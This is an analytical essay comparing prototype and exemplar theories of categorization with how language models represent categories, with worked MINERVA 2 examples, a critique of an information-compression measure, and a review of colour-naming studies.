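*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) showed how stored instances can produce an abstraction. In Hintzman's computer model, MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own trace. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the model returns their weighted sum.

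Suppose a pattern has six features, each equal to 1 or −1, and the prototype has six 1s. A learner sees three patterns, each of which differs from the prototype in two features:

- A = (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- B = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1)
- C = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

Their average is ⅓ for every feature, so it points in the same direction as the prototype. A learner who stores only this average has abstracted the prototype without seeing it.

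MINERVA 2 stores A, B and C instead. It calculates similarity as the number of matching features minus mismatches, divided by six, then cubes the result to get each trace's activation. The prototype has a similarity of ⅓ to each trace, so each gets an activation of 1/27. The weighted sum is 1/27 for every feature, which again points in the direction of the prototype. Here the averaging happens at recall, and the details of the three patterns remain in memory.

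The sum of the activations measures how familiar a pattern seems. The table compares this sum with the cosine between the pattern and the stored average. The new pattern differs from the prototype in its first and third features.

| Pattern | Cosine with the average | Sum of similarities | Sum of cubed similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, never seen | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| A, seen before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
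| New pattern | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The first two columns are the same because comparing a pattern with each instance and adding the results gives the same result as comparing it with the sum of the instances. Without the cube, the two theories would make the same predictions here. Cubing makes close matches count for far more than distant ones, so the model can distinguish an old pattern from a new one that is just as far from the prototype.

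With so few traces, the prototype seems much less familiar than A, unlike in the experiments. With more instances, the prototype can seem the most familiar. Suppose there are ten, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the prototype and 0.25 to the others. The familiarity of the prototype is then 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25, compared with 1 + 9 × 0.25³ = 1.14 for an old pattern and about 10 × 0.25³ = 0.16 for a new one. A system can therefore respond most strongly to an average it has neither computed nor seen, so Posner and Keele's result doesn't show which theory is right.

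### Findings that separate the theories

People usually classify old distortions better than new ones, which suggests that they remember at least some instances. But how their performance changes with distance from the prototype can favour a stored average. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* used people's similarity ratings to work out what each theory predicts. Training patterns surround the prototype at a distance, so moving a test pattern towards the prototype brings it only a little closer to them on average. If people compare the test pattern with the training patterns, they should therefore accept it only slightly more readily as it nears the prototype. Acceptance should rise steeply if they compare it with the prototype instead, and it did when people learned such categories.

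*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Smith and Minda in which the prototypes of two categories were 000000 and 111111. Most of the other members differed from their prototype in one feature, but each category had an exception. The exception in the 000000 category was 111101, which shares only one feature with that prototype and five with the other. Anyone who compared it only with the two averages would always misclassify it. People's answers fit prototype theory better early in training and exemplar theory better later.

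This resembles what Feldman's theory requires, since averaging works for the regular members but the exception has to be memorized. The order also matches that of Chatterjee's image classifiers, which learned correctly labelled images before those with scrambled labels. People may therefore use both averaging and memorization, depending on how much practice they have had and how well an average represents the category.

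### Human categories and more than 40 models

Shani and colleagues used three classic collections of human judgements, two by Eleanor Rosch from 1973 and 1975 and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg from 1978. Together they contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of typicality, or how good an example of its category people consider each item to be. A robin is a typical bird, for example, and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

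The models had between 300 million and 72 billion weights and included BERT, GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The study left out closed models such as GPT-4 because its method requires access to a model's internal vectors. The first version of *From Tokens to Thoughts* used only static embeddings, the vectors that models assign to tokens before processing them. The revised version, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, covers more models and also examines the activations in every layer when a model processes a sentence such as "This is a robin."

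The researchers used k-means clustering to find a model's categories. It starts with a set of centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They compared the groups with human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Static embeddings scored about 0.45 and the best layers about 0.55, and BERT-large reached about 0.60. Larger models did not do systematically better in English, and word2vec's fixed vectors rivalled the best layers of modern models.

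The exact figures are doubtful because a more detailed table in the paper gives static scores of only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the table's columns may be mislabelled, since it lists negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative. The finding that models recover broad categories better than chance is more reliable than the figures for how close the match is.

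The researchers compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The table shows some of the rank correlations. "Best layer" means the layer whose clusters matched human categories best. Word2vec has only one set of vectors.

| Model | Rosch 1975, static | Rosch 1975, best layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg, static | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best layer |
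|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| T5-large | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Most of the language models' correlations with human typicality scores were below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best were often worse at typicality than the static embeddings, so a model can group birds together without placing robins nearer the centre than penguins. However, according to the captions, the comparison was with the centre of a cluster, not with the category name, and higher human scores mean less typical. If so, a positive correlation would indicate disagreement unless the researchers had reversed the scores.

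### Categories during training

Shani and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B through 57 saved versions, from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens of training. The match with human categories improved rapidly at first and then gradually. The best match was initially at layer 28 and later moved towards the middle of the network. Other measurements, such as how many dimensions the activations effectively used, also changed quickly and then slowly.

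This looks much like the two phases that Conklin and colleagues found, but training often starts quickly and then refines slowly, and this need not involve compression. The scores also fluctuated considerably between neighbouring versions, and the smooth curve that Shani and colleagues highlight uses only six of the 57 versions.

### The price of a category

The claim about compression rests on a score that adds the cost of recording an item's group to the spread within groups:

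L = I(X;C) + β × D.

X is the item and C its group. I(X;C) is the number of bits that the group reveals about the item, and D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The researchers set β to 1. If there are N items and group c has n_c of them, the first term is

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

If each of the 552 items in Rosch's 1975 collection has its own group, it takes 9.1 bits to specify an item's group, and there is no spread within groups. Putting all the items in one group takes no bits but leaves all the spread. A lower L is supposed to indicate a better compromise between bits and spread.

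K-means clusters had a lower L than human categories for most of the cluster counts tested. Human categories also had higher entropy, a second measure of variation among the vectors within each group. Shani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people sacrifice compactness for richer and more flexible concepts.

The formula does not support the conclusion that people preserve richer meaning. It counts spread within a group as lost meaning, so a high score due to spread would indicate that human categories lose more meaning. The conclusion comes from the researchers' interpretation and from the typicality results.

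### Whose distances count

The comparison also uses the model's distances to measure human categories. Suppose a model places four animals on a line that mostly reflects whether they fly: robin at 2, bat at 1, penguin at −1 and dog at −2. With two groups, k-means puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the dog. People divide them into birds and mammals. Each division has two groups of two, so specifying an animal's group takes 1 bit in either case.

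| Division | Average squared distance | L |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat; penguin and dog | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and penguin; bat and dog | 2.25 | 3.25 |

If the line reflects anatomy instead, with the robin at 2, the penguin at 1, the bat at −1 and the dog at −2, the two scores change places. The division into birds and mammals was less efficient only because it fitted the first line poorly.

In Shani and colleagues' comparison, k-means has a built-in advantage over human categories because it searches for the division into a given number of groups that has the least spread, and spread is one of the two terms of L. The human categories were not fitted to the model's vectors. K-means can miss the division with the least spread, which is one reason to repeat it from 100 random starts, as Shani and colleagues did.

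The paper reports no control for this advantage. Its other checks vary the starting points of the clustering, the value of β and the prompts, but they all still use the model's distances. A fairer test could measure both sets of groups using distances from people's similarity judgements, or from a second model not used to form the clusters. Another could compare human categories with random groups of the same sizes, to show how much of the available structure the human categories capture.

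The first term also has a problem, because it is small when the groups are very unequal in size. For ten equal groups it is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If 543 of Rosch's 552 items fall in one group and each of the other nine has its own, it is only 0.17 bits, although this division provides almost no information about any item. K-means can produce groups like these if a few unusual words lie far from all the others. The paper lists L scores between 1.3 and 2.5 for 13 models. Ten equal groups would score higher than that even with no spread, so those scores must come from fewer groups or from unequal ones.

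A low L was not clearly related to ability either. Across the 13 models, L had a correlation of −0.20 with scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU (p = 0.51), though a moderate relationship could easily be missed with so few models. Static embeddings also had a lower L than contextual activations, even though they matched human categories less well.

Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture every aspect of human concepts and call them one lens among many. The result therefore shows only that human categories differ from the tightest groups in a model's vectors, a much narrower claim than saying that people and models follow different strategies.

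### Whether a single vector is a fair test

The weak typicality results depend on the vectors but not on k-means. When a model splits a word into several tokens, the static measure averages their vectors. Items in this test averaged 2.2 tokens in Llama and 1.65 in BERT. Cheng and colleagues observed that transformers recognise multi-token names in their early layers, and the static vectors come before those layers. Splitting can't explain everything, because Gemma also averaged 1.65 tokens per item but scored lower than BERT in the detailed table.

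Cosines can also mislead when all the vectors share a large component. If two vectors share a component of length 3, and each adds a component of length 1 that is perpendicular to the shared one and to the other vector's, their cosine is 0.9 even though they have nothing else in common. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) therefore removes the average vector and the few strongest directions from transformer embeddings before comparing them. It gives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which can answer questions, the same prompt as the human participants.

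A different way of obtaining a model's concepts gives much better results. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models some completed examples, then gave them a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". They represented each concept by the activations that its description produced, which avoids the ambiguity of a word such as "bat". With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B named the right concept 89% of the time.

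The researchers compared these activations with human judgements. For a standard set of word pairs, similarity in the model had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for static word vectors. When people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the activations predicted their choice 52% of the time and the static vectors 43%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Clusters of the model's vectors also matched human categories more clearly than clusters of the static vectors did.

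Part of the improvement could come from the descriptions. A dictionary-style description of a robin is likely to mention that it is a bird, a fact the model has to supply itself when given only the word. Still, Xu and colleagues show that a model can represent relations between concepts far better than its single-word vectors suggest.

Asking a model directly for typicality ratings can also bring results closer to human judgments. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports two studies by Heyman and Heyman. In 2019 they found that static embeddings predicted typicality poorly, and in 2024 that ChatGPT's ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. ChatGPT may have learned some of this from published ratings or from psychologists' favourite examples. Even so, low correlations for embeddings do not show that a model lacks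 information about typicality.

Closed models may still stay closer to the centre of a category when they generate their own examples. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared successive responses from people with those from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People made larger jumps in meaning between responses, and their responses lay farther from the centre. This is consistent with Shani and colleagues' claim that models compress more than people. But a model can give mostly common answers even if it also represents unusual ones, so a narrow range of answers is weak evidence that its representation of the category is narrow.

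### Colour names and an outside target

The information bottleneck measures how much information a category gives people about something outside a model's own space, so it doesn't require measuring spread within that space. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) applied it to colour names in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. If a language had only one colour word, a speaker would need no bits to encode a colour, but a listener would learn nothing about it. More words convey more about the colour but require more bits. The researchers found that colour names in many languages come close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and accuracy, though each language balances the two differently.

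This complicates the idea that human categories are inefficient. With a target that matters for communication, they compress about as well as possible.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to choose an English name for each of 330 standard colours, presented as numbers or images. Many models used simpler naming systems than English speakers do. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to use more complex systems that were closer to English. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came closest.

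Models could do well here by repeating patterns from their training text, so Imel and Zaslavsky also tested them with invented words. They gave a model a few colours with random labels and had it label all 330. Each later round used a sample of the previous round's answers as its examples. Changes accumulate over the rounds and reveal the learner's own tendencies. In an earlier experiment with people, random labels turned into regular systems like those of real languages after 13 rounds.

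The models also moved towards more efficient systems, but most settled on simple ones. Only Gemini 2.0, a closed model, reproduced the wide range of compromises that people had reached. These results support part of Shani and colleagues' conclusion, since most models ended up with coarser categories than people. But they don't support the idea that people give up efficiency to get richer categories, because the human systems were richer and still close to the theoretical limit of efficiency.

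The target still favours people in one respect, because accuracy in these studies depends on CIELAB, a colour space built to match human vision, just as spread in Shani and colleagues' study depends on the model's vectors. Human vision is a sensible standard for colour words, since people use them to tell each other what they see. For a category such as furniture, researchers first have to decide what the name should convey, such as how an object looks or how people use it, and that decision can change which categories count as efficient.
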